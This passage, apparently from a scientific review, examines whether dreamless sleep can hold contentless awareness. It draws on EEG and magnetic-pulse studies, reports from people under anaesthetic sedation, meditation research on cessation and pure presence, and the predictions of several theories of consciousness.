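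That comparison is between states, so it has the same problems as comparing waking with sleep. In *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience* (2021), Aamodt and colleagues looked within sleep and measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of ordinary EEG, without any pulse. They kept volunteers awake all night, then woke them repeatedly as they slept the next morning. Complexity fell as NREM sleep deepened but did not distinguish reports of dreams from reports of nothing. It was higher at the back of the head when dreams were more perceptual and less thought-like.

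*EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (2023) compared 99 reports from N2 and again found no difference between dreams and reports of nothing. It also did not reproduce the earlier link with perceptual dreams. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, a 2026 review, reports the same lack of difference between dreaming and not dreaming in people sedated with propofol.

The complexity of brain recordings made without a pulse follows the sleep stage better than it follows what people report within a stage. The measure may be too crude to pick up the change when a dream starts, and it may also fall in deep sleep for reasons that have little to do with experience.

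### Magnetic pulses during NREM sleep

*Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* combined pulses with repeated awakenings in six people over 29 nights. The researchers aimed the coil at the upper parietal cortex, gave a pulse about every two seconds during NREM sleep, and then woke the sleeper. They excluded 29 awakenings after which people were unsure of their answers. The other 187 produced 70 descriptions, 39 white dreams and 78 reports of no experience. The researchers grouped the white dreams with the descriptions.

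They did not calculate perturbational complexity. They looked for signs of bistability in the response, and found two in the last 30 seconds before awakening:

- About 200 milliseconds after the pulse, the EEG showed a larger negative wave, resembling a slow wave, when the sleeper went on to report nothing.
- Activity at 8 to 13 cycles per second stayed in step with the pulse for a median of 159 milliseconds before reports of nothing and 190 milliseconds before reports of experience. In people who were awake it lasted 226 milliseconds.

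Neither difference was present two minutes before the alarm, as we would expect if the reports concerned only the last moments of sleep. Faster activity stayed in step with the pulse for about the same length of time in both groups.

The sample was small, at six people, and one person's responses did not follow the same pattern as the others'. After that person's fourth night, the researchers therefore increased the strength of the pulse and analysed only the later nights. The original pulse may well have been too weak, as they suspected. But because they changed the setting in response to the results, the later agreement between participants is less convincing.

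Lee and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings, so their study is not a replication. They measured how closely pairs of electrodes stayed in step during the 400 milliseconds after a pulse. Before reports of nothing, electrodes were more closely in step at low frequencies. They also formed tighter clusters at the back of the head, meaning that two electrodes in step with a third were more often in step with each other. All six people showed the clustering difference in the slowest frequency band.

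Neither the strength of the activity nor the direction of influence between the front and back of the brain differed between the two kinds of report. Lee and colleagues think slow, local synchrony may be a better sign of unconsciousness than the amount of slow activity. However, nearby electrodes pick up some of the same signal through the skull, which can make the activity beneath them look more synchronized than it is. The team recommends repeating the analysis with methods that correct for this.

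### What the markers are calibrated on

In all of these comparisons, the no-experience group is supposed to show what the brain does without consciousness. If contentless sleep exists, recordings of it would also be in that group and would help define what unconsciousness looks like.

Suppose slow activity at the back of the head averages 10 units before dreams and 20 units when people are truly unconscious. Suppose also that half of those who report nothing had a bare sense of presence, as Michalak's volunteers said when asked. If researchers group together everyone who reports nothing, the difference they measure between that group and dreamers depends on the activity in people with a sense of presence. The difference would be 5 units if that activity averages 10, and 10 units if it averages 20.

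| Slow activity during a sense of presence | Average for everyone who reports nothing | Measured difference from dreams |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as in dreams | 15 | 5 |
| 15, halfway between | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 20, as in unconsciousness | 20 | 10 |

In the top row, slow activity tracks consciousness, whatever its content. Mislabelling half of the group halves the measured difference and makes the group more varied. If the standard deviation within each true group is 10, the true difference is one standard deviation but the measured difference is only 0.47 standard deviations, so a study would need more than four times as many awakenings to detect it. This might explain some of the weak results, although a marker that doesn't work would produce weak results too.

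In the bottom row, slow activity tracks content, so the mislabelling doesn't shrink the difference, which is as large as it would be if every report of nothing came from an unconscious person. The researchers would think they had found a good marker of consciousness, even though half of the people it identified as unconscious would have been conscious.

More generally, let *D* be the true difference between dreaming and unconsciousness, and let *m* be the share of the no-experience group who had a sense of presence. Let *s* be how closely the recordings of people with a sense of presence resemble those of dreamers, from 0 (like those of unconscious people) to 1 (like those of dreamers). The measured difference is *D* × (1 − *m* × *s*). Researchers cannot work out *D*, *m* or *s* from the measured difference alone.

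The same applies to predictions. Siclari's computer was right 21 times out of 26 when it predicted that a volunteer would report no experience. If volunteers would have reported a sense of presence in half of those 21 cases, it correctly identified unconsciousness only 10 or 11 times out of 26, about 40%.

There is some reason to think that these markers track content. In the magnetic-pulse study, the response became more like a slow wave as people's dream reports got shorter, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.21). This could mean that the sleepers were less conscious or that their experience had less content. Siclari and colleagues note that parts of the hot zone seem well suited to simulating a world, which happens in dreams but not in a bare sense of presence.

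Munoz-Musat and colleagues found signs that when awake volunteers' minds were blank, cortex at the back of the brain went quiet and distant areas shared less information. The study did not establish whether the volunteers stayed conscious during those blanks. If they did, a quiet posterior cortex can accompany a lack of content in someone who is conscious.

The white dreams can't show whether the posterior marker needs content, because the sleepers may have had some and forgotten it.

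Siclari's team proposes that strong slow activity at the back of the brain prevents experience, and that when slow activity is weak, the pattern of fast activity determines what the experience is of. This predicts that sleepers who felt present but had no content should have weak slow activity, like dreamers, and little of the extra fast activity that goes with particular contents.

### A three-way comparison

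To test that prediction, researchers would have to compare recordings made before three kinds of report: an experience with content, a sense of presence with no content, and no sense of presence at all. White dreams should form a separate group, because nobody knows whether they had content. Researchers could train a program to distinguish recordings with reported content from those with reported unconsciousness, then apply it to the recordings with reported presence but no content, which were left out of its training.

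| Presence recordings resemble | Explanation in terms of consciousness | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Those from before content | The marker tracks consciousness, and it continued without content | The sleepers had been thinking and forgot the thoughts |
| Those from before reported unconsciousness | The marker tracks content and misses contentless experience | The sleepers were unconscious and wrongly said yes to the question about presence |
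| Neither | Contentless experience has its own pattern of activity | Presence reports come from lighter sleep |

Researchers can partly test the rival explanations. If the presence recordings resemble those that preceded reports of content, researchers can check whether they look most like the ones that preceded reports of plain thinking. In Siclari's REM recordings, thought-like dreams were accompanied by more fast activity towards the front of the brain, and perceptual dreams by more towards the back. To check for lighter sleep, researchers could analyse the data both with and without matching for slow activity elsewhere in the brain, since matching might remove a real effect.

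Analysing only the seconds before the alarm would also help test whether the sense of presence arises during waking. If recordings from those seconds already differ between reports of presence and reports of unconsciousness, the yes and no answers reflect something about sleep, though that could still be how easily the person will wake. A team that did not know the answers should do the analysis, as in the Dream Catcher experiment, but with many more recordings.

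Michalak and colleagues have the data for a first attempt, since they recorded with 256 electrodes and asked about presence. They did not compare the two kinds of "nothing" in their brain analyses, but they have made the data behind their figures public, so part of that comparison may be possible without recording new sleepers.

Researchers would also need to test other sleep stages, because a difference that occurs only in N2 might reflect the difference between lighter and deeper N2, while a sign of contentless awareness should also appear in N3. If people reported nothing after 41% to 50% of awakenings from N3, as in the pooled database and the 2026 multisensory study, and had felt present in half of those cases, researchers would need 400 to 500 awakenings from N3 to collect 100 presence reports. At the rate Michalak's team collected awakenings from N2, that would take about 75 to 95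 nights. It would probably take longer, because N3 is concentrated early in the night and repeatedly waking people from it disturbs their later sleep.

Testing a marker of contentless sleep would be even harder in REM sleep, because researchers would first have to find enough people who had no dream to report. In the larger project from which Siclari's team drew its first group, only 6 of 69 people had reported a dream after at least one awakening from REM sleep and no experience after another.

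## Is there a clear case of unconsciousness to compare sleep with?

Sleepers who report nothing may include both unconscious people and people with a bare sense of presence, so they make a poor standard of unconsciousness. Researchers could avoid this problem if everyone accepted some state outside sleep as unconscious. They could then compare brain recordings from that state with recordings from dreamless sleep to see how similar they are.

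A state used for comparison with sleep would need evidence of unconsciousness besides the person's report of experiencing nothing, or it would be no clearer a case than sleep. It would also have to be fairly similar to sleep, because otherwise a difference between the two states' recordings might come from a drug or an injury.

The vegetative state is not a clear case of unconsciousness. Noreika, Jylhänkangas and colleagues (2011), in *Consciousness lost and found*, cite brain-scanning studies in which some vegetative patients carried out mental imagery tasks when told to. General anaesthesia is more often used for the comparison. In a search for signs of unconsciousness, Darracq and colleagues classed both propofol anaesthesia and NREM sleep as unconscious states. Their evidence for propofol was that none of the eight volunteers remembered anything after recovering.

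### What people report after anaesthetic drugs

Noreika and colleagues gave 40 healthy young men one of four drugs, ten men per drug. They increased the dose until each man stopped reacting to the command "Open your eyes!", and interviewed him a few minutes after he began responding again. Most of the men who had received dexmedetomidine or propofol came back for a second session, making 58 sessions in all. After 34 of these sessions (59%), the men reported experiences, such as playing football before everyone suddenly turned into pirates.

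*Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* (Valli, Radek and colleagues, 2023) gives the detailed interview results from the experiment in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*. The 39 men squeezed a handle to show whether a sentence made sense, and the researchers counted a man as unresponsive when he reacted to none of ten sentences. An experimenter then called his name and nudged his shoulder while the drug was still flowing. If he came round, the team interviewed him and let him drift off again. Finally, they raised the dose by half and interviewed him after he recovered.

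The table adds a third study, *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, and gives the share of interviews in which people reported experiences.

| Drug | Noreika and colleagues | Valli and colleagues | *Decreased Thalamic Activity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexmedetomidine | 14 of 19 (74%) | 31 of 46 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Propofol | 7 of 19 (37%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
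| Sevoflurane | 6 of 10 (60%) | not tested | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Xenon | 7 of 10 (70%) | not tested | not tested |

Someone who does not respond after one of these drugs may well be dreaming. But the rates of dreaming for propofol vary twofold, so knowing which drug a person received is little help in judging whether they were conscious.

Some of the reported experiences may have occurred before or after the unresponsive period. Akeju, Loggia and colleagues (2014), in *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness*, object that Noreika's team raised the dose gradually, so the men were lightly drugged for an unknown amount of time and could have dreamed then. They also cite evidence that dreams under anaesthesia probably occur as people wake up.

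Noreika's team have some evidence that the dreams did not happen while people were going under or coming round. Five men reported experiences after one dexmedetomidine session and not after the other. A monitor that rates brain activity from 0 (a flat EEG) to 100 (fully awake) averaged 59 while they were unresponsive in the sessions with experiences and 47 in those without. The readings did not differ while the men were going under or coming round, although we might expect them to if the dreams had happened then. But the comparison covers only five people, and the three men who reported experiences after only one of their two propofol sessions showed the opposite tendency.

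In Valli's study, the men reported experiences about as often after the higher dose (71%) as after the first period of unresponsiveness (76%). This doesn't count against the idea that only lightly drugged people dream, because the men could have dreamed while the drug was wearing off. The interviews after the higher dose typically took place 15 minutes after the infusion stopped for propofol and 32 minutes after for dexmedetomidine.

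Researchers can only interview people they can rouse. Ten of Valli's 39 men could not be roused from their first period of unresponsiveness, and they had more of the drug in their blood than the others. If any of the men were unconscious, it was most likely these ten, and we have no reports from them for that period.

### Sedation and NREM sleep compared

Valli and colleagues later used the same interview to study 37 of the same men in NREM sleep. The men were kept awake for 30 hours and then fell asleep in a scanner in the afternoon. They described an experience in 64% of the 73 interviews after sleep, compared with 70% of the 76 after the drugs. They reported the equivalent of a white dream in another 7% after sleep and 9% after the drugs, and recalled nothing in the remaining 29% and 21%.

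Most of these experiences were related to the research setting, such as people moving chairs in the next room. The interview may have encouraged such reports, since it asked the men directly whether they had heard anything or experienced anything related to the room. If we count only reports that included a dream, the rates fall to 33% after sleep and 43% after the drugs. Men woken from N3 described an experience 79% of the time, far more often than in most sleep studies, perhaps partly because of these questions, the noisy scanner or the lost night's sleep.

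The delay before the full interview also made the results harder to interpret. As soon as a man came round from the drug, an experimenter asked, "Did you have a dream?" The full interview came after a scan, about seven and a half minutes later on average. In 15 of the 76 cases, the man said no to the first question but later described something from the laboratory. He may not have thought of it as a dream, or he may have heard it during the scan, when he was responsive again. Not counting these 15 reports would lower the rate from 70% to 50%.

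Even at the lower rate, reports from drug-induced unresponsiveness look much like reports from NREM sleep. People sometimes describe an experience, but when they don't, we can't tell whether they had one. A sleep researcher who used light sedation as the standard of unconsciousness would therefore face the same uncertainty as with sleep.

### Do complexity measures pick out the unconscious?

Perhaps brain recordings could identify which sedated people are unconscious. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) tested a quicker variant of perturbational complexity and the Lempel-Ziv complexity of ordinary EEG in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*.

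The team gave 20 volunteers propofol, adjusting the dose for each person until only strong stimulation could rouse them. They gave up to 300 magnetic pulses, recorded a final minute of EEG without pulses, and then woke the volunteer by squeezing a shoulder muscle hard and shouting their name. While the drug was still running, they asked "What did you experience?" and then "Did you experience anything?" They did this up to three times with each person.

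Of the 52 attempts to wake a volunteer, 24 produced a report of some experience and 5 a report of none. In the other 23, the volunteer did not wake, did not answer or could not be understood. People reported an experience in 83% of the attempts that gave a usable answer. That figure could mislead, because the people who mumbled or failed to wake may have been the most deeply affected. If there was no experience in any of the 23 unclear cases, the share for all 52 attempts would be 46%. If there was an experience in every one, it would be 90%.

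Both measures were much lower under sedation than in wakefulness, but neither separated the reports of experience from the reports of none.

| Measure | Awake, eyes closed | Sedated, all recordings | Sedated, experience reported | Sedated, no experience reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the response to a pulse | 53.6 | 22.1 | 21.7 | 27.3 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity of the EEG | 0.309 | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.270 |

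The response to a pulse was more complex in people who reported nothing, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.59, and 0.49 for the EEG measure, in a comparison that also included the uninformative awakenings).

The study could have missed a real difference because the no-experience group had at most five awakenings. The pulse measure also averaged responses over about ten minutes and stopped a minute before the awakening, whereas the reports concerned the last moments before it. The magnetic recordings were noisy because sedated people moved and an experimenter had to hold the coil by hand. The EEG measure avoids the timing problem because it came from the minute just before the awakening, and its result agrees with the earlier studies of NREM sleep.

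The drop in complexity from wakefulness is more informative than the failed comparison. Bajwa and colleagues point out that the values under sedation largely overlapped with those researchers usually associate with unconsciousness, although most volunteers who could answer said they had been dreaming. If the reports are right, low complexity alone does not show that a person is unconscious. It may reflect poorer or less vivid experience, disconnection from the room, or less frequent dreaming, and the study cannot show which.

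The volunteers may also have invented some of their dreams. Propofol can make people talkative, and a person shaken awake by strangers may feel obliged to answer. The team told the volunteers beforehand that reports of having experienced nothing were just as welcome. After each awakening, they asked the volunteer which countries various real and made-up cities were in, and found that people rarely fabricated an answer.

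### Forgetting under anaesthesia

Bajwa's volunteers could also repeat five words on waking, which shows that their memory worked once they were awake. It does not show that they could remember any experiences they had under sedation, and anaesthetic drugs are well known for preventing such memories.

Noreika and colleagues describe a model in which a fairly low dose suppresses memory, a slightly higher one removes consciousness, and a much higher one stops people moving. On this model, people given doses between the first two have experiences that they will not remember. Valli and colleagues therefore say that a lack of recall after these drugs shows only amnesia.

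Reports collected after full recovery are especially weak evidence. The volunteers in *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* were anaesthetised in Liège, as Darracq's were, and some may have been the same people. After propofol or xenon, only one reported any experience, a vague sensation with xenon. But seven of Noreika's ten men reported experiences with xenon, and most of Bajwa's volunteers who could answer reported them with propofol. The Liège volunteers may have been unconscious because their anaesthesia was deeper, or they may have forgotten more by the time anyone asked.

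Surgical patients pose the same difficulty. In *A comparative study of patient satisfaction about anesthesia with dexmedetomidine*, 98% of people who had dental surgery under general anaesthesia remembered nothing between falling asleep and waking, compared with 17% of those who had lighter sedation. Valli and colleagues cite studies in which 22–28% of patients under general anaesthesia remembered dreams when interviewed immediately afterwards. Surgical patients are more deeply anaesthetised than these volunteers were, so they may really dream less often, but they also often receive several drugs that affect memory.

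Some drugs might in principle remove the contents of consciousness and leave the rest, which would be useful for studying contentless experience. Mashour and Hudetz sort anaesthetics roughly by whether they affect the level of consciousness or its contents. They think dexmedetomidine mainly lowers the level, by acting on the brain's sleep and arousal centres, while ketamine mainly disturbs the contents, by disrupting communication within the cortex. Propofol does both. But ketamine does not remove the contents, since people come round from it describing vivid dreams. Mashour and Hudetz also doubt that level and contents can be separated completely, and say we couldn't speak of a level of consciousness if there were no content at all. Their scheme therefore offers no drug-induced example of consciousness without content.

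### Does lost time show that someone was unconscious?

People often say that anaesthesia feels different from sleep because the time disappears. *Drifting off to sleep*, a BJGP Life essay on how the two differ, describes waking from a dreamless, uninterrupted night with a sense that a lot of time has passed. By contrast, some surgical patients interviewed for *Patients’ perioperative experiences of an opioid-free versus opioid-based care pathway* remembered a very quick procedure and then suddenly waking up.

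If sleepers retain a sense of duration and anaesthetised people don't, we might conclude that sleepers were dimly aware of time passing. Dreamless sleep would then involve some consciousness, and anaesthesia would be the clear case of unconsciousness. This would support Windt's suggestion that a bare sense of time can survive the loss of all other content.

The evidence that anaesthesia shortens felt time is weak. *Patient-Reported Outcomes After First Pulmonary Vein Isolation for ParoxYsmal Atrial Fibrillation* reports on people treated for an irregular heartbeat. Patients under general anaesthesia judged the procedure to have been shorter than sedated patients did, but their procedures may in fact have been shorter. A fair test would have the same people sleep and undergo anaesthesia on separate occasions for equal lengths of time, with no clock or daylight visible, and ask them each time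 how long it had lasted.

Even then, a simpler explanation for a clear difference would be that the sleeping brain keeps time unconsciously and anaesthesia disturbs its clock. Some people can wake at a chosen hour without an alarm. *Sleeping with time in mind* (Verga, D'Este and colleagues, 2023) describes an early twentieth-century experiment in which people who normally woke at eight tried to wake at three, five or six, and came closest in the later part of the night. Verga and colleagues reason that to wake at a chosen time, a sleeper must store that time, keep estimating how much time has passed, and regain control when the time comes.

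The ability to wake at a chosen time seems to be uncommon. Across the 17 studies in the review, 125 of 715 participants (17%) were self-awakeners, and most studies accepted any awakening within about half an hour of the target. A restless sleeper might succeed by waking several times and checking how light it was. But if even a few people can time their sleep, their brains must track the hours somehow, and the task doesn't require them to feel those hours pass.

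Anaesthesia seems to disturb the body's clock. Bees navigate by the sun, using an internal clock to allow for its movement. In *General anesthesia alters time perception by phase shifting the circadian clock*, researchers anaesthetised honeybees for six hours during the day. The bees then flew off in systematically wrong directions, as they would if their clocks were set to the wrong time. In people, *The implications of circadian rhythms for anaesthesia* reports that sleep timing does not return to normal until at least a week after surgery, though the surgery itself might account for part of that.

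A shifted body clock could make a patient misjudge the hour on waking, whatever the patient had experienced. So differences in the sense of elapsed time don't show that sleepers were aware and patients were not. It would be better evidence if sleepers who report a sense of presence judged the time since their last awakening more accurately than sleepers who report unconsciousness from the same stage. An unconscious clock should be equally accurate in both groups, unless it runs better in lighter sleep.

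### A gap in meditation

Some experienced meditators in the Theravada Buddhist tradition report events called cessations, usually lasting a few seconds, in which experience stops altogether and then starts again. If the reports are accurate, cessation would be unusually useful to compare sleep with, because it involves no drug or injury and the person can report on it almost immediately afterward.

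Chowdhury, van Lutterveld and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation “cessation” experiences using EEG spectral analysis*, studied one man. He was a 51-year-old meditation teacher with an estimated 23,000 hours of practice, and was also a co-author. Over 29 recording sessions, he graded each cessation by how clearly it matched a description of the approach, the gap and the return. The team analysed 37 of the 46 events with the top grade and compared them with 27 stretches of ordinary meditation from the same sessions.

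Each cessation came with an involuntary eye blink that showed up in the recording. To check the timing, the meditator pressed a button after each of seven cessations in one session, typically less than four seconds after the blink, so he had little time to forget anything.

Brain activity at 8 to 13 cycles per second (alpha) began to weaken about 40 seconds before the gap and was weakest just after it. Activity at 4 to 8 cycles per second (theta) rose modestly beforehand. Slow activity did not change significantly. But the blink and other movements spoiled the recording of the gap, so the team discarded about six seconds around each event. The data therefore cover the approach to a cessation and the recovery from it, but not the cessation itself, which is the part needed for a comparison with sleep.

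The changes beforehand also have a more ordinary explanation. Darracq and colleagues note that falling alpha activity has long been regarded as a sign of falling asleep. The meditator, sitting still with closed eyes, might have slipped into a microsleep for a second or two. He would notice the break because he was paying close attention, whereas most people would miss it. Chowdhury and colleagues see cessation as an ability that comes with mastery, and selecting events by the meditator's grades picked out those that best fitted that idea.

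The meditator could not observe his own unconsciousness either. He could notice only that his experience after the event was not continuous with his experience before it. Chowdhury and colleagues say that cessation, unlike sleep, involves almost no awareness of time having passed. But many people who describe pure awareness in meditation also say they had no sense of time during it. If an awareness had neither contents nor duration, someone looking back might find nothing between the moments before and after it, and call it a gap.

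Still, cessation counts against the idea that people report nothing only because they fail to notice their awareness. Advaitins say that consciousness never lapses, so anyone attentive enough should find awareness where others find a blank. Yet this meditator reported a blank after training his attention for decades. Advaitins can reply that he overlooked the awareness or forgot it, but then they can no longer cite meditators' skill at noticing as a reason to trust those who report unbroken awareness in sleep.

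### What could serve as the reference?

The best candidate for a clear case of unconsciousness is anaesthesia deep enough to suppress nearly all the electrical activity of the cortex. Noreika's volunteers were far from this, with monitor readings averaging 62 on a scale where a flat EEG scores zero. Few people would expect someone with a flat EEG to be dreaming, but they are assuming that experience needs an active cortex, since nobody can rouse the person for an immediate report.

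Researchers could still use such a state to rule out bad markers. If a proposed sign of consciousness were present in someone with a flat EEG, they would have good reason to drop it. But the EEG in N3 has large slow waves and looks nothing like a flat one, so finding a difference between the two states would not show that deep sleepers are conscious.

Deep anaesthesia also removes consciousness and its contents together. A marker of either would disappear, so researchers cannot use anaesthesia alone to work out which of the two a marker follows. They would need a second state in which the contents have gone and consciousness remains, but the usual examples from meditation turned out to include feelings such as calm and joy. They could get closer by comparing silent awareness with cessation in a single meditator who reports both and whose cessations don't spoil the recording.

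## What do theories of consciousness predict about sleep without content?

If researchers knew what a brain needs to have an experience, they could check whether a sleeping brain has it, regardless of what the sleeper remembers. They would then have less need for a state that everyone accepts as unconscious to compare it with. Theories of consciousness are attempts to identify what the brain needs, but most were built to explain how people become conscious of particular things. Proponents of integrated information theory have discussed an awareness that remains without objects or mental action since at least 2014, so *Reducing and deducing the structures of consciousness through meditation* goes too far in claiming that none of the popular theories explicitly discusses it. For the other theories, we mostly have to work out for ourselves what they predict about sleep without content.

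### A silent cortex and a disabled one

Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how much the parts of a system can affect one another as a single whole. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, argue that the back and centre of the cortex are best suited to this because neurons there form dense grids. The cerebellum has four times as many neurons as the cortex, but they work in largely independent groups, and widespread damage to it does not directly affect consciousness.

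Integrated information theory holds that a silent neuron can still contribute to experience, as long as it would have responded if its inputs had been different. Similarly, a working smoke alarm's silence indicates that there is no smoke, while an alarm with a dead battery is silent whether or not there is smoke. Tononi and Boly call a cortex inactive if its neurons are silent but able to respond, and inactivated if they can't respond. *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, a 2014 paper on the theory, gives the example of a drug that switches off neurons that were already silent. Their activity stays the same, but they stop contributing to consciousness.

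In slow-wave sleep, the cortex gives much the same response to different inputs, a brief burst of activity followed by silence. Suppose a group of neurons can receive four equally likely inputs. If each input produces a different response, the response carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about which input arrived. If all four produce the same burst and silence, it carries 0 bits. The theory's own measure is much more elaborate, but it also collapses when different inputs produce the same response.

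So a sleeper with no images or thoughts could be either conscious or unconscious. The sleeper should be vividly conscious if the back of the cortex is quiet but free of slow waves, and should have no experience if neurons there keep falling silent after every input, even if they fire a lot in between.

Tononi and Boly also predict that the contentless experience would feel like open space. They argue that the causal relations within a grid of neurons match the way regions of space overlap and contain one another, so an inactive cortex made up mostly of grids should support that feeling. A feeling of time passing would need a different, one-directional kind of grid, which they expect to find mainly in areas that deal with sound. Windt, by contrast, found a "now" without a "here" easier to imagine than a "here" without a "now". Michalak's definition of presence did not mention space, so a sleeper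 who had felt only space might have said no when asked about presence.

Such an experience would be far from minimal. The theory describes an experience as a structure of distinctions and the relations among them. A system of *n* on/off units can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations, so three units allow up to 7 distinctions and 127 relations. These limits grow so quickly that Tononi and Boly regard even the experience of pure darkness and silence as immensely rich. A sleeper with no thoughts and no experience of objects might still have a great deal of content in the broadest sense.

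The predictions come from reasoning about very small systems, because nobody can calculate the full measure for a human brain. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists the search for good approximations as ongoing, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the prediction about silent neurons as still being evaluated.

### An empty workspace

According to global workspace theory, many specialised networks in the brain work at once, each unconsciously carrying out its own task. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a network of neurons with long connections that makes it available to all the other networks.

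*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* gives three necessary conditions for information to become conscious. Neurons in the relevant sensory areas must represent the information. Their activity must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a wider network that includes parietal and prefrontal areas. The whole assembly must then "ignite", meaning its activity sustains itself across much of the brain.

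A sleeper with no images, sensations or thoughts fails the first condition, so nothing ignites and there should be no experience. Srinivasan similarly argues that if people can be conscious without content, they are conscious when nothing is being broadcast, which seems to contradict the theory.

A workspace might nevertheless be ready to broadcast while it is empty. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, found a state like this in a computer simulation. Their network had four levels of simulated cortex joined by long connections, and a single vigilance setting representing the influence of the brain's arousal systems. When they raised the setting to a precise threshold, fast rhythms of around 40 cycles per second appeared. The network then stayed fairly quiet, but a strong enough stimulus could ignite it for 200 to 300 milliseconds.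 At higher settings it ignited without any stimulus, in one pattern after another, which Dehaene and Changeux compare to William James's stream of consciousness.

They call the quieter condition vigilance and describe it as a state of consciousness in the sense that being awake is one. They call ignition "conscious access." If experience comes only with ignition, a network that is ready but has not ignited has no experience. A workspace theorist could hold that readiness also has its own feel, but the theory would then need a second explanation of experience, which the simulation doesn't provide. According to Srinivasan, Bernard Baars, who first proposed the workspace as a psychological theory, seems sympathetic to the idea of consciousness without content.

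The brain might instead broadcast information about its own condition, something like "I am here". Srinivasan points out that this would count as content. It would also fit the reports of sleepers who told Michalak's team that they had felt present but had nothing on their minds. If the brain does this, the theory predicts that a sense of presence during sleep involves an ignition, with activity across frontal and parietal areas.

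It is unclear whether sleepers can be in the ready state, because Dehaene and Changeux left the slow rhythms of sleep out of their simulation. At very low vigilance, no stimulus could ignite the network, however strong. They also describe an intermediate state with almost no spontaneous activity, in which only intense and lasting stimuli cause ignition. They compare it to the minimally conscious state, in which patients with brain damage show fluctuating signs of awareness. A light sleeper whom a loud noise can rouse might be in a similar state.

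### Representing oneself as conscious

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a second state that represents it in the right way. If someone's brain registers a red light, for example, the sight becomes conscious only when they also represent themselves as seeing red. *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* quotes the philosopher David Rosenthal's requirement that one be "subjectively aware of oneself being in that state". *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (Weisberg, 2020) distinguishes versions in which the second state resembles a perception from versions in which it is a thought.

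Some theories hold that a person is conscious only if they represent themselves as being in a mental state. A sleeper without contents seems to fail this requirement in two ways. They have no perception or thought to represent, and if they also have no sense of self, they cannot represent themselves as being in any state. The simplest prediction is that such a sleeper is unconscious.

But some higher-order theorists accept that the second state can occur without the first. On their view, people who represent themselves as seeing red have an experience of red even if nothing in their visual system represents it. A sleeper might likewise have an experience of presence just by representing themselves as present, with no perception or thought behind the representation. The second state is not normally conscious itself, so the sleeper wouldn't notice having a thought, which could explain why the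 experience seemed empty. The experience would still be about the sleeper, so higher-order theorists could accept a report of "I was there" more easily than Windt's "now" without a self.

### A model of alertness

Contentless sleep is easiest to accept under Metzinger's proposal, which requires the brain to represent only its own alertness. According to Srinivasan, in the 2020 version the cingulo-opercular network, a set of brain areas, maintains this alertness. A sleeper should have bare awareness for as long as the brain models its own alertness and represents nothing else.

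It is hard to say when that happens in sleep, because a model could represent low alertness as well as high. Srinivasan also notes that the brainstem's arousal signal is continuous but the model of it is not. If so, the awareness might come in separate moments, even if it seemed unbroken to the sleeper.

### Recording pure presence

Boly and colleagues (2024) tested part of the prediction about silent neurons on awake meditators. They asked whether people can be vividly conscious while most of the neurons that support experience are firing very little. They studied pure presence, which practitioners describe as a vivid and often luminous sense of vast space, with no thoughts, objects or self. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* explains that meditators cannot signal the state while it lasts, so they report it afterwards.

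Few people can reach this state reliably, and a noisy brain scanner makes it harder. The team therefore took EEG equipment with 256 electrodes to closed retreats and recorded long-term practitioners of Zen and of Vajrayana, a form of Buddhism practised mainly in Tibet and the Himalayas. The funder's description of the project, Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Establish That Human Consciousness Can Be Vividly Present*, lists seven comparison conditions:

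- mind wandering during meditation;
- watching a film;
- imagining the same film again;
- active thinking;
- open presence, another form of meditation;
- resting with eyes open;
- resting with eyes closed.

In pure presence, the EEG was weaker across a broad range of frequencies. Gamma activity was lower than in all of these conditions, most consistently at the back of the head. Slow activity at 1 to 4 cycles per second was also lower, so the recordings did not resemble deep sleep.

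The comparisons rule out some simple explanations. Meditators whose minds wander are sitting in the same posture in the same room, so neither posture nor room explains the difference. Imagining a film involves plenty of content but nothing on a screen, so the result doesn't depend only on what the meditators were seeing.

However, scalp recordings can only suggest that neurons were firing less. Muscles in the face and scalp also produce fast electrical signals, and a deeply absorbed meditator's muscles may be more relaxed than those of someone watching a film. Tononi and Boly mention this problem and call the study exploratory. The funder describes the results as preliminary, with a larger group to follow.

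The prediction also requires the quiet cortex to be ready to respond, and the EEG doesn't show whether it was. Researchers could test this with magnetic pulses during pure presence. If the prediction is right, the cortex should give a complex response even though its spontaneous activity is low.

A workspace theorist could accept the recordings, because gamma activity should fall when no content enters the global workspace, but would question whether the meditators were conscious the whole time. Someone who briefly thought "how still it is" might later remember being aware throughout.

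### Other recordings of contentless awareness

Winter, LeVan and colleagues (2020), in *Content-Free Awareness*, studied one former monk who had meditated for more than 50,000 hours. They recorded his EEG while scanning him with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain. He rested for five minutes, did three short tasks, and then meditated for 30 minutes.

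On a ten-point scale, he rated the amount of sensation and thought at 8 outside meditation and 2 for the meditation as a whole. His ratings for the experience of time and space were 9 and 1. He said he was awake throughout, and that in the last few minutes he had no thoughts, no sense of self, time or space, and no awareness even of the scanner's noise. The team therefore compared the last five minutes with rest and with five minutes from the middle of the meditation.

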